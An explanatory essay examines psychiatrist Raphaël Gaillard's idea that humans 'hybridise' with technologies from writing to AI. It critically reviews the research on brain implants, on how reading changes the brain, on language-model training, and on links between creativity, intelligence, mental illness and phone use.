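# Raphaël Gaillard on how the human brain extends itself and what AI changes

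## Who Gaillard is and what "hybridisation" means

Raphaël Gaillard (born 1976) is a French psychiatrist and neuroscientist. He heads a psychiatric division at Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris and belongs to the Académie française, which compiles the official dictionary of French. His second book, *L'Homme augmenté* ("Augmented Man", 2024), is about what happens to human brains as people join them to machines, including artificial intelligence. Its main idea is that people merge with their technologies, that merging changes people, and that this began with writing. Gaillard calls this merger hybridisation (*hybridation* in French).

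Gaillard came to the subject as both a doctor and a laboratory scientist. The historian Pascal Ory described his training in the speech that welcomed him into the Académie, *Réponse de M. Pascal Ory au discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard* (2025). Gaillard studied medicine, then entered the École normale supérieure in biology and chemistry, then trained in hospitals, where he spent two years in infectious diseases, intensive care and night ambulances before choosing psychiatry. According to the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, he received his medical degree in 2004 and his doctorate in neuroscience in 2007. The neurologist Lionel Naccache supervised both theses. Gaillard first researched how the brain recognises written words, and later worked on ketamine, an anaesthetic that psychiatrists also use against severe depression. He became a professor in 2012. His division has 190 beds and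 treats about 12,000 patients a year.

The first book, *Un coup de hache dans la tête* ("An Axe Blow to the Head"), argues that madness and creativity are related but not the same. It won an Académie prize in 2022. *L'Homme augmenté* came out in January 2024, and on 25 April the Académie elected Gaillard, its youngest member. He took his seat on 22 May 2025, succeeding the former president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. *Discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard* (2025) is about Giscard's eloquence and its decline. According to Ory, Gaillard is working on a third book, about how uncertainty pushes people into adopting beliefs.

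### Strong and weak hybridisation

Gaillard gave his plainest definition of hybridisation in an interview with Cathy Premer, *Moins on est connectés après l'avoir été, mieux on se sent…*, for a Swiss magazine. "When humans invent technology, they transform themselves," he said, giving the wheel as an example. He concludes that nobody can think about people and technology separately. He grants that AI will upset the labour market, but he thinks which jobs it takes matters less than what its users become. According to the publisher's summary of Gaillard's *L'homme augmenté* (2024), people will use AI everywhere and all the time, as they use their phones, and may even take it into their bodies, and the challenge is to hybridise with it successfully rather than compete with it.

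That last step separates his two forms of hybridisation. Strong hybridisation ("deep" in the magazine's English version) uses brain implants. Gaillard says it already exists, and cites people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who can write again. Weak hybridisation is the kind everyone with a smartphone has.

This definition is very wide. If it includes the wheel, the phone and the electrode, then "people will hybridise with AI" predicts almost nothing, since people hybridise with whatever they invent. The content has to come from the other half of the idea, that the person changes, and for a neuroscientist the obvious place to look for that change is the brain. The brain can alter its connections through learning and use, a capacity called plasticity. *L'Homme augmenté* (2024), a review in the French foresight journal Futuribles, quotes Gaillard as saying that learning modifies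 the brain and lets it perform in new ways, that the brain is never finished, and that culture "attempts to complete it, but without ever succeeding."

Plasticity also makes the labels "strong" and "weak" a little misleading, because they refer to where the device is rather than how much it changes the user. A tool that never touches the skull can still reshape the brain of a person who spends years learning to use it. The book counts as weak hybridisation by this classification, yet Gaillard thinks it was the greatest hybridisation so far.

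### How a paralysed person types with an implant

Still, the implant is the place to start, because researchers can record the user's brain while the user learns. The implant is a brain-computer interface, which records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026) describes one that works as a keyboard. Two people used it, one with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease that causes paralysis, and one with a spinal cord injury. They type by trying to move their fingers as if on an ordinary QWERTY keyboard, not by thinking of words, and the computer works out which keys they are trying to press.

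*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues, 2026) describes the implants of the man with the spinal injury, known in the trial as T18. He has six small grids of 64 electrodes each, four on the left side of his brain and two on the right, for 384 channels in all. The grids are in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. The electrodes pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons, and software tracks how often the voltage on each channel crosses a threshold and how strong the signal is.

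T18 then tried, on cue, to lift, press down or curl each of his ten fingers, for a total of 30 movements. His fingers stayed still, but the attempts produced patterns of brain activity that a computer could tell apart. The researchers assigned the movements to the keys of the keyboard and trained a recurrent neural network, a program suited to signals that change over time, to turn the activity into keystrokes. On its own, the network got about 10% of characters wrong on average, and between 8% and 14% depending on the session. A second program then improves the sentence using statistics on which short runs of text are common. This program is a 5-gram language model, which is far simpler than the large language model behind ChatGPT. So the software contributes some of the text that reaches the screen, even though the purpose of the device is to let a man speak for himself.

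The user also has to learn, and this is the part most relevant to Gaillard. T18 began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. The decoder's design stayed fixed during that time and its accuracy didn't improve; daily recalibration only compensated for drift in the signals. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the man's own improvement. Over the weeks, his patterns of brain activity for different keystrokes drew closer together, and the more compact they became, the faster he typed. Some of the changes appeared only on the left side of his brain, the dominant side in a right-handed man.

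This is among the most direct observations so far of plasticity in a human-machine pairing. But it comes from one man over seven typing sessions, and the link between compactness and speed is a correlation, so faster typing might itself make the patterns more compact. Still, the gain in speed is large and hard to explain unless the man himself was learning.

Jude and colleagues report a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) adds that both participants used the device where they live, and compares the error rate to that of able-bodied typists. But Nature Asia gives the speed as 81% of what an able-bodied person manages on a smartphone, and the participant with ALS reached only 47 characters a minute.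 The top speed is an improvement on earlier implants, but not an enormous one. The 2024 review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports about 40 characters a minute for people who picked out letters with a cursor, and 90 for a man who imagined writing by hand.

Speech is faster than any of these. The most impressive result so far, at least for everyday use, comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Their participant is a 45-year-old man with ALS who can no longer speak intelligibly. When he tries to speak, electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex pick up the attempt. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make, and a language model assembles the sounds into words from a vocabulary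 of 125,000.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with no researcher present. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up. He averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. An earlier speech implant had reached 78 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, but nobody had shown unsupervised use lasting this long.

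The headline accuracy of over 99% of words comes from tests in which he read out sentences from a screen. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as exactly right at the first attempt, corrected another 13% himself and judged 26% mostly right. He also found his own way of using the machine, at first voicing his words as best he could and later only mouthing them. Mouthing tired him less, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

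### From repair to augmentation

All of this is repair, which restores what illness or injury took away. Augmentation, in the strict sense, means raising the abilities of a healthy person. Gaillard holds that the two lie on a continuum. He told Premer that the "same technology" can do both, and the Futuribles reviewer reports that the book stresses both this point and trials in which the brain assimilates the implanted prosthesis.

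T18 makes the first half of this plausible. If a paralysed man's premotor cortex can learn a new way of typing through electrodes, there is no obvious reason why an uninjured one couldn't. But a healthy person who had brain surgery to get one of today's implants would communicate more slowly with it than by hand or voice. The typing implant is slower than typing with two thumbs, and the speech implant runs at 56 words a minute, against 90 to 170 for ordinary speech in the 2024 review. The continuum may well exist, but for communication devices all the evidence is about restoring lost abilities. The claim that the same technology will take anyone past the normal human level is a forecast.

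According to the reviewer, Gaillard argues that hybridisation would bring a healthy person only a focused gain, because repairs involve only part of the brain. Electrodes in the premotor cortex might one day make a person type faster, but they won't improve what the person writes. Gaillard also worries that the gains would be uneven (an artificial retina sharpens sight but not hearing), that only a few people could afford them, and that manufacturers could go bankrupt and leave people with implants that nobody maintains. He seems to be describing the continuum more than recommending that anyone move along it.

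France's national ethics committees for the life sciences and for digital technology took up the same questions in a joint opinion of February 2026, the CCNE's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026). They recommend banning invasive brain devices outside medical indications. They concede that the distinction between care and augmentation is open to question, but don't think this strengthens a healthy person's case for an implant. Present and near-term uses concern only severe illness or disability that resists other treatment, and without a medical reason even an insistent request could never justify the operation. A French surgeon who operated without such a reason would commit professional misconduct and risk criminal prosecution.

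The committees are more pessimistic about the science than Gaillard, who expects a narrow gain. They suspect it might weaken other abilities. Regions of the cortex specialise but constantly interact, and in the rare patients who acquire a striking new talent after a brain injury, other intellectual abilities usually decline. The committees are reasoning by analogy with damaged brains and offer this only as a possibility, but it gives a reason to doubt that enhancing one ability would leave the others intact.

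The committees also dismiss as science fiction both "complete" hybridisation between human and machine and the idea of pouring large amounts of information into a brain through a digital port. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Gaillard, because his strong hybridisation needs only an implant and a person whom the implant changes, and T18 meets both conditions. Their complaint about language applies to him better. They want writers to explain or avoid phrases such as "using a computer by thought", because these suggest magical powers and hide what the devices do. Gaillard talks about restoring writing by thought alone, and his publisher promises a paralysed man who can "transmit his thoughts", although T18 actually transmits attempted finger movements.

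The disagreement, then, is over how much the continuum matters. The claim that a continuum exists is about technique, and it can be true even if the law draws a firm line across it, as it does with many drugs. If legislators follow the committees, strong hybridisation in France will remain limited to patients, and everyone else will undergo only the weak kind.

The book moves from brain-machine interfaces, which Elon Musk's company Neuralink promotes as humanity's defence against AI, to other ways of augmenting the brain. According to the Futuribles reviewer, its first and longest part starts with lost movement, speech and memory, then turns to techniques for strengthening memories or getting rid of unpleasant ones, and then to drugs. It groups coffee and tea with cocaine, amphetamines and Ritalin as stimulants that people take to think better, all of which carry risks. Gaillard gives more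 space than the reviewer expected to psilocybin and ketamine, which he considers useful for treating deep depression and studying consciousness. He then discusses old and new research on how alternating between waking and sleeping affects creativity.

The second part describes the drawbacks and ends by predicting an epidemic of mental disorders. Gaillard does not reach what he calls his central hypothesis until the third part, around page 245 of 347 according to Ory. It concerns books, which need no electrodes or battery to store one person's knowledge outside the head so that another person can take it in.

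## Writing and reading as the first augmentation

Gaillard's case for the book is short. He gave nearly all of it in a single answer to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and it breaks down into five steps:

1. Writing puts a person's knowledge outside the head. The book, Gaillard says, is "the first external hard drive".
2. Reading takes that knowledge back in and changes the reader, who hybridises with it.
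3. Together, writing and reading gave each human being the knowledge of all the others.
4. AI is a second merger of the same kind, an echo of the first.
5. So the first merger can prepare people for the second.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, and Gaillard calls it a hypothesis, which he puts as a question (why not suppose that one prepares for the other?). Others state it more or less strongly. In its summary, the publisher claims only that writing was a success and that people would do well to take inspiration from it. Ory describes a hope that the first merger will serve as a preparatory course for the second and spare it some wrong turns. The Futuribles reviewer calls reading "the prerequisite for all our future hybridizations". Taking inspiration from writing is hard to object to, but calling reading a prerequisite is a much stronger claim, because it implies that people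 who read badly will also get less out of AI, or come to more harm from it.

The third step needs a correction too. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain* that writing dates from about 3300 BC, but literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. For about five thousand years, then, the great merger was limited to a small minority, and everyone else got the benefits second-hand if at all. Gaillard worries about a similar inequality with brain implants, which only a few people could afford.

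Gaillard grants that reading has harmed some readers, citing Emma Bovary and Don Quixote. Emma, the heroine of Flaubert's novel, imagines her life as a love story and eventually kills herself. Cervantes's Quixote has read so many romances of chivalry that he attacks windmills. Gaillard borrows the novelist Daniel Pennac's pun "textually transmitted diseases", but concludes that reading has on the whole been a great success.

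Both patients are fictional, so they illustrate a danger but don't show how large it is. They are still a problem for the fifth step, because both are heavy readers and reading did not protect them. If reading prepares anyone for AI, it must be a kind of reading that keeps some distance from the text. That is hard to reconcile with another point in the Futuribles review, that reading makes people intelligent and the content is not important, since Don Quixote's whole problem was the content of what he read.

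### Does reading change the brain?

Researchers can test the second step in the laboratory, and Gaillard did some of this work himself. In the 1990s and 2000s, brain scans showed that a small region at the lower left rear of the brain, which neuroscientists named the visual word form area, became active when people read. But the scans showed only a correlation. People with strokes in the region often had trouble reading, but their damage always extended into neighbouring tissue, as Scientific American's *Controversial Theory Linking Reading Ability to Specific Brain Region Gets a Boost* explains.

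A 46-year-old man with epilepsy provided clearer evidence. To stop his seizures, surgeons had to remove a small piece of cortex in this same area. Gaillard and colleagues describe his case in *Direct Intracranial, fMRI, and Lesion Evidence for the Causal Role* (2006). Before the operation, they tested his reading, scanned him while he looked at words, faces, houses and tools, and recorded from electrodes inside his brain. All the results were normal. He recognised long words as quickly as short ones, and the region responded to words within a fraction of a second, even when they appeared too briefly for him to notice.

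Two weeks after the surgery he complained that reading was hard, and tests showed that he had become much slower with longer words. Six months later he still needed about 100 milliseconds more for each additional letter. He recognised faces, houses and tools as well as before. When the researchers repeated the scan, only the responses specific to words had disappeared.

This is strong evidence, though from a single case, that the man's fluent reading depended on that piece of cortex. It doesn't show that reading gave the region its special role. He had been reading for decades before anyone scanned him, and the region might have had that role all along.

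To find out, researchers needed adults who had never learned to read. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 people in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The 22 late learners make the study valuable because most earlier work had compared people who went to school with people who didn't, which mixes up the effect of reading with the other effects of schooling.

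The better a person read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to writing. This held even among people who had never gone to school, so schooling alone can't explain it. In good readers, written sentences also activated much of the left-hemisphere network that handles spoken language. Literacy also altered how an area that processes speech sounds responded to speech. Most of these changes appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. But those readers used a wider network than the other readers, including areas that other studies link to slow, effortful reading.

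Dehaene and colleagues also looked for losses. Evolution had no time to produce a brain region for reading, so they expected reading to take over cortex with an older function, an idea they call recycling. They found some competition at the site of the word area, where the response to faces was weaker in literate people than in illiterate people from a similar social background. The effect was modest, and the spots that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected.

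The study's weakness is that it compares different people at one moment. They were not randomly assigned to learn to read, and only ten were illiterate. Later researchers therefore followed people while they learned. Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013), in *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 adults on an intensive literacy course. Their early response to words grew as their reading improved, while ten similar adults who did not take the course showed no change. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026) cites this study as part of the evidence that some major changes come within the first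 few weeks of lessons. It also cites evidence that existing connections may determine where in the brain the word area appears.

In the best-designed study so far, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024), researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language and measured the magnetic fields of their brains before and after. The visual cortex changed differently in the two groups, and because assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the teaching. There was no clear trade-off between responses to words and responses to faces and objects, which counts against the simplest version of the recycling idea.

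Newer work supports the 2006 result. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, passed a weak current, usually for ten seconds, through the same region in a 38-year-old woman who already had electrodes in place because of her epilepsy. During stimulation, she could read words only letter by letter, but she could still write, name objects and read numbers. Stimulating nearby sites did not have this effect. Yet the brain can partly compensate for damage to this region. Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues (2012), in *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, describe a stroke patient with extensive damage there who regained the ability to read many words aloud, but did worse with longer words.

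Reading does change the brain, so Gaillard's second step is well supported. But the studies measured responses to words, faces and checkerboards, and they don't show that reading makes people intelligent, which is how the newspaper summed up his view in a heading. One editorial, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (2015), describes a large study of children in which learning to read had no visible effect on general tests of visual skill, let alone on reasoning.

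According to Futuribles, Gaillard bases the larger claim on a correlation between children's performance in mathematics and their progress in reading. The correlation is plausible, but good teaching, a quiet home or a quick mind would improve both, and children have to read most mathematics problems before they can solve them.

The changes also depend on what people learn to read. Taylor, Jowett and colleagues (2026), in *The Nature of a Writing System Shapes the Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms*, taught 24 adults two invented scripts, one alphabetic and one in which each symbol stood for a whole word. After two weeks, reading the alphabetic script relied more on a pathway that connects print to sound. If two scripts can change the same person's brain in different ways, there is little reason to expect a chatbot to change it in the same way as a book.

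### What ChatGPT's training says about reading

Gaillard also draws an argument for the power of reading from AI. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that ChatGPT became intelligent by reading millions of pages rather than by looking at millions of images. He calls this the most powerful demonstration to date of what reading does to a brain, which is to produce the head "well made rather than well filled" that Montaigne wanted.

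Whether this works depends on what "reading" means for a machine. A large language model is a network of simple units with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Software splits an enormous body of text into words and parts of words and turns each piece into numbers. The network receives a sequence of pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that the piece that actually came next would have been slightly more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct piece, so a confident mistake is penalized most heavily. After trillions of these corrections, the network has absorbed grammar, facts and common patterns of argument, because all of them improve its predictions.

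Predicting text is only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, as they did for the first ChatGPT. Current models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, which is closer to practice than to reading. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a computer program, software checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Many models also learn from images, which software divides into small patches and turns into numbers, much as it does with words. Gaillard's contrast between pages and pictures therefore fits current models less well than it fit the first ChatGPT, although most of what they learn still comes from text.

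Part of the comparison does apply to people. Gaillard says intelligence is what emerges in a network of neurons after texts have passed through it, whether or not the network stores them. A model keeps no copy of most of the pages it was trained on, only the adjustments they caused. Readers also forget most of their books, but the brain studies suggest that learning to read leaves a lasting trace. The success of language models also shows that text contains far more usable structure than many people expected.

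But the model is a poor guide to what reading in particular contributes. In the first stage of training, it learns everything from text, though transcripts of enough conversations would also teach it language. A child can already speak, reason and find things around the house before the first reading lesson. The illiterate adults in Dehaene's study understood spoken instructions, including ones to do simple sums, and their brain activity on these tasks looked like that of the readers. ChatGPT therefore shows what a machine can extract from language, which people learn mostly by listening.

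Large models also train on trillions of words, whereas someone who read for an hour a day for sixty years, at 200 words a minute, would read about 260 million. People become intelligent on a tiny fraction of the text that models use, or on none, so much of their intelligence must come from something else. Gaillard's own study of one man with epilepsy is better evidence of what reading does to a brain than ChatGPT is.

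### Plato's objection and Alombert's

Even if reading did everything Gaillard says, AI might not be a merger of the same kind. The most serious problem for the analogy is that generative AI produces text itself, while a book only stores thoughts that somebody had.

The argument over what writing does to the mind goes back to Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), the French philosopher Anne Alombert retells the dialogue's myth, in which the god Theuth offers writing to Thamous, king of Egypt, as a remedy for memory. Thamous replies that writing will weaken memory, because people who can look things up will stop exercising their own, and that they will repeat what they have read without understanding it. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a word that means both remedy and poison.

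The Futuribles reviewer connects the same dialogue with Gaillard's view that writing relieves the memory and frees the brain for other things, which is close to the reverse of what the king says. History supports Gaillard more than Thamous. People probably did lose some of their power to memorise, but they gained libraries, and the trade was a good one because writing took over only the storage. People still had to understand what they read and work out what to write.

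Alombert argues that people who ask ChatGPT for a text now delegate expression as well as memory. Expression draws on a writer's memories and experience, which no one else shares exactly, and on imagination, because a writer has to imagine a reader. People risk losing the ability to express themselves by delegating it, just as the Greeks risked losing the ability to memorise.

She is criticizing the promoters of AI in Silicon Valley, not answering Gaillard, and she agrees with him on the starting point. In Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026), *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a three-way conversation, she says that intelligence has always been artificial, "from knapped flints to ChatGPT", and that it is a mistake to compare human and machine intelligence as if they were rivals. She is also wary of people who announce a total break with the past, but she does see something new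 in text that can be produced without interpretation at any point. One AI writes a prompt, another turns it into a document, and a third uses that document as its prompt.

This bears on the weak point in Gaillard's five steps. In the merger with books, one person put knowledge into words and another took it back in by reading. AI can both write the words and summarise them for the intended reader. By hybridisation, Gaillard meant a change in the person, but someone who uses AI for both tasks gains a document and may not change at all.

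Alombert's argument about originality is weaker. She argues that language models compute the most probable expressions from past ones, and so eliminate whatever is original. That describes the first stage of training better than the later ones, where a model can be rewarded for any correct proof, however unusual. Probability alone therefore does not rule out new ideas. The worry about uniform prose is more plausible, since nothing comparable rewards a model for having its own style. Alombert blames the harm on the companies that control the technology and does not think it is inherent. She offers Wikipedia, where people write, debate and correct articles together, as an example of software that serves collective thinking.

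A reply to Alombert can be reconstructed from Gaillard's remarks to Le Quotidien du Médecin about training doctors, although he has not given Alombert this answer himself. He says that doctors will use AI every day, but that they must first have absorbed enough medicine to find their way. Some of that knowledge will fade, but they still have to learn it because learning it shapes the connections in their brains. The same goes for expression. He says that talking with ChatGPT can help students learn to build a patient's story, but that they must already be able to construct one themselves. He adds that an AI can do little with doctors' badly written notes.

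On this view, Alombert's point is a reason to read and write more, and the analogy still holds. Because AI can produce text, people need to have written some themselves before they can judge what it gives them. Reading prepares them to use AI just as learning arithmetic prepares them to use a calculator.

The reply works for Gaillard, who had read and written for decades before ChatGPT appeared, but it is less reassuring about a child who encounters chatbots while still learning to read and write. People have to read a book to get anything out of it, whereas a chatbot will produce a finished essay whether or not the user could have written it. Something other than the tool therefore has to ensure that people follow the order Gaillard recommends, learning first and using AI afterwards.

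## The price Gaillard expects: more mental illness

Gaillard thinks the merger with AI will make more people mentally ill. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that anything as complex as the human brain has "bugs", which people experience as mental disorders, and that a brain augmented by technology will have more of them.

An older opinion piece in Le Quotidien du Médecin sets the argument out more fully. It was written by a philosopher who advised the journal Le Débat and a professor of psychiatry who headed a division at Sainte-Anne, a post that matches Gaillard's. They were responding to Neuralink, to Laurent Alexandre's 2017 book *La Guerre des intelligences*, and to the hope that augmented people could keep up with AI.

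They start from the brain's ability to represent things that are absent. A person can turn an object over in the mind without seeing it, and so can think well beyond the immediate surroundings. But if these representations drift even slightly, the person may no longer be able to tell them from the reality that other people share, and may begin to hallucinate or hold delusions. They conclude that mental illness is a consequence of the power that makes people human. Sometimes, they write, "the brain, which supports the whole human edifice, cannot bear itself." If so, a more powerful brain will bring more mental illness.

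Gaillard suggests a mechanism in his first book. In the passage Ory quotes, distant neurons in a monkey's brain synchronise in a way that keeps their exchanges reliable, whereas human neurons exchange more information, but less reliably.

The opinion piece ends with the prediction that mental illness will exclude far more people from augmentation than money will. Its two authors expect a division between people who can bear augmentation and people who can't, deeper than the division many people expect between those who can afford it and those who can't. Gaillard keeps this idea in *L'Homme augmenté*. According to the Futuribles reviewer, he foresees some people reaching new heights while others, unable to cope with all the new features, end up as "zombies".

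The last step of the argument is the weak point. Even if people suffer from delusions because they can represent absent things, and animals without this ability don't, that comparison between species doesn't settle what happens when one species becomes a little more capable. Flight makes plane crashes possible, yet modern airliners crash far less often than early aeroplanes did. Greater capability brings more breakdowns only if reliability fails to keep up, and that needs separate evidence.

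The prediction is also hard to check because the authors expect symptoms and diagnoses to change along with augmentation. A future rise in recorded illness could come partly from a change in what psychiatrists count as illness.

### Talent and illness in the same families

Gaillard's evidence for the earlier steps comes from his first book, on madness and creativity. Ory names two Nordic researchers, Jon Karlsson and Simon Kyaga, as sources of that evidence.

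Karlsson (2004), *Psychosis and academic performance*, studied families in Iceland, which has a small population and unusually complete records. He identified 180 men born between 1851 and 1940 who had come top of their school year. He then checked how many of them and their close relatives had ever entered the country's mental hospital with a psychosis, which he defined to include severe mood disorders. At the general population's rate of just under 1%, he expected 1.4 cases among the graduates and found 4. Among their 1,016 parents, siblings and children, he expected 8.4 and found 22.

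Karlsson then looked at the best students of 1931 to 1960 by subject. He expected 6.7 cases among the relatives of the humanities students and the same number among those of the mathematics students, but found 7 and 17. The ratios are striking, but the numbers are very small, and Karlsson warns that only the overall findings will bear statistical analysis.

Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2011) ran a much larger study, *Creativity and mental disorder*. They used Swedish registers to find everyone who had been a hospital inpatient with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression between 1973 and 2003. They matched each patient, and each relative who had none of the three diagnoses, with ten people of the same sex and birth year. They then used census returns to see who had a creative profession, meaning an artistic job or university teaching. In the table, 1.00 means that a group was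 as likely as its matched controls to have a creative profession.

| Diagnosis | Patients in the study | Patients | Healthy parents | Healthy siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 54,042 | 0.98 | 1.55 | 1.36 |
| Bipolar disorder | 29,644 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Depression | 217,771 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.94 |

The pattern for schizophrenia fits the kinship that Gaillard, in the words Ory quotes, sees between madness and creativity. The patients were no more likely than anyone else to have a creative profession, but their healthy parents and siblings were. (More than half of the patients with schizophrenia had no usable occupation in the census, against a fifth of their controls, so their own figure mostly describes those well enough to work.)

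Kyaga's team conceded that a job title is a crude measure of creativity, according to Psychiatric News' *Genes May Be Missing Link Between Creativity, Mental Illness*. As a check, the team ran the same comparison on accountants and auditors, and neither people with bipolar disorder nor their close relatives were over-represented in those jobs. A follow-up, *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (Kyaga, 2012), covered forty years and a wider range of diagnoses. It included 1.2 million patients and again linked creative professions with bipolar disorder, according to Studium Generale Groningen's *Creativity and madness*.

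Families share homes as well as genes. Kyaga and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two by comparing half-siblings who share only a mother, and usually grow up together, to those who share only a father. They found no consistent difference, though their estimates were imprecise.

Geneticists later tested the link directly using polygenic risk scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of an illness. *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (2015) found that Icelanders with higher scores for either illness were more likely to belong to an artistic society or have a creative profession. The Icelandic sample included 86,292 people, according to CultureCase's *Creativity's genetic similarity to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (2016). The result also held in about 35,000 people in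 Sweden and the Netherlands, where creative people were nearly 25% more likely than others to carry the variants, according to deCODE's *Genetics of thinking differently*. But the psychiatrist Jordan Smoller called the overlap "relatively modest" in Bioscience Technology's *Genetic link between creativity and schizophrenia may exist* (2015).

Newer evidence of a link between bipolar disorder and creative work is mixed for patients and stronger for their relatives. In *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations* (2024), people with bipolar disorder were 50% more likely than others to be musicians but less likely to have other creative jobs. Their healthy siblings were 16% more likely to be writers and 28% more likely to be architects or visual artists.

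Researchers also disagree about which talents are involved. Karlsson found the excess among mathematicians, but a 2023 review, *Navigating the multiple dimensions of the creativity-mental disorder link*, describes the link as weaker in science than in the arts. The link is also statistical. The Mental Elf's commentary on Kyaga's study points out that most creative people are not mentally ill and that most mentally ill people are not unusually creative.

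So there is decent evidence that some inherited traits raise both the risk of psychosis and the chance of creative work. Calling the illness a "price" further implies that it persists because the traits are useful, an idea Karlsson also favoured. But new harmful mutations also arise in each generation, and if they account for much of the risk, the usefulness of the traits doesn't explain that part.

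Depression doesn't fit the pattern. It was by far the most common of the three diagnoses in the Swedish registers, but neither people with depression nor their siblings were more likely to do creative work. This matters because Gaillard's evidence about technology concerns anxiety and depression.

### Does more ability mean more illness?

If a more powerful mind were a more fragile one, the cleverest people should be at the greatest risk. The best data point the other way. *IQ and Schizophrenia in a Swedish National Sample* covers 1,204,983 men who took an intelligence test at 18 to 20. Their later risk of schizophrenia rose as their scores fell, all the way along the scale, by 3.8% per point on average. If that average held throughout, a man who scored 15 points below another would have had about 75% more risk. (The real slope was steeper at the bottom of the range than at the top.)

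This is hard to reconcile with Karlsson's four top graduates, but a sample of over a million counts for more than four cases. Some of the low scores may have been early signs of undiagnosed illness, which would exaggerate the slope, but the exaggeration would have to be very large to reverse the relationship. Kyaga and colleagues also found lower scores in men with each of their three diagnoses and in those men's relatives, although men in creative occupations scored higher than average. Greater general intelligence therefore doesn't seem to explain why patients' families are more creative.

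Gaillard could answer that adding abilities to a brain that evolved without them is different from being born clever. That is fair, and writing, his favourite example, is the natural test because it is such an addition. If adding abilities leads to more mental illness, the spread of literacy should have produced a great deal of it.

The filling of asylums in nineteenth-century Europe is weak evidence that reading causes mental illness. Literacy was spreading at the time, but asylums were also being built, people were moving into cities and factories, and ideas about whom to confine were changing. Gaillard told Premer that mental disorders seem to have existed in every period and among every people, and put schizophrenia at 1% of the population and bipolar disorder at 2%. Disorders found everywhere can still be more common in some places, but his remark gives little support to the idea that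 books set off an epidemic. He also counts the merger with writing as a success.

He therefore has to explain why the second merger will cause so much more mental illness than the first. When he talks about phones, he leans towards speed as the explanation. He told Premer that the brain has barely changed since people were hunter-gatherers, and that evolution did not prepare it for a "tsunami" of information. He cites the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who said in 2010 that people produce as much information in two days as humanity had produced up to 2003. Most of that is data nobody looks at, so it is a poor measure of the load on anyone's brain. Nor does evolution explain the difference between the two mergers, since it did not prepare the brain for reading either.

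In the theory about representations, people fall ill because their minds have become more powerful, whereas in the overload theory they fall ill because they take in too much, whether or not their minds have gained anything. The overload theory is easier to believe of a teenager with a phone, but the illness would then result from how much people use a technology, which they can change, rather than being an unavoidable consequence of intelligence.

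### Phones, fibre and fatigue

Gaillard told Premer that anxiety and depression have been increasing for about twenty years, and have doubled in the last ten among people aged 12 to 25. He accepts that doctors now record more cases but doesn't think this can explain such a large rise. He suspects technology is one cause among several, including ultra-processed food, chemicals that disrupt hormones, and disorientation among young people who fear climate change and world war and have lost faith in politics.

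Gaillard says that to prove a cause, researchers must compare two groups that differ only in whether they were exposed to it, which is often hard to arrange. He concedes that the case against technology is not beyond dispute, and calls it a body of converging evidence with three parts.

The more time young people spend online, the worse their mental health is. The causation could run in either direction, since unhappy teenagers may well turn to their phones.

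His second piece of evidence is from Spain, where researchers found a strong correlation between the spread of high-speed fibre across regions and the decline in young people's mental health. This is better evidence, because teenagers don't decide when their region gets fibre. If their mental health worsens in each region soon after fibre arrives, their unhappiness can't explain the correlation. But companies tend to lay cable first where customers are numerous and well off, and those places may differ in other ways, including how readily families see a doctor. Fibre also brings games and films and lets parents work from home, so even a firm result would not show that social media was responsible.

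Gaillard thinks the best demonstration is the third, which is that people who have been connected feel better the less connected they are afterwards. This evidence is weaker if people chose to give up their phones, because they may already have been recovering or may have been changing several habits at once. Randomly assigning people to disconnect would remove that problem, but they would still know which group they were in, and those who expected to feel better might report that they did.

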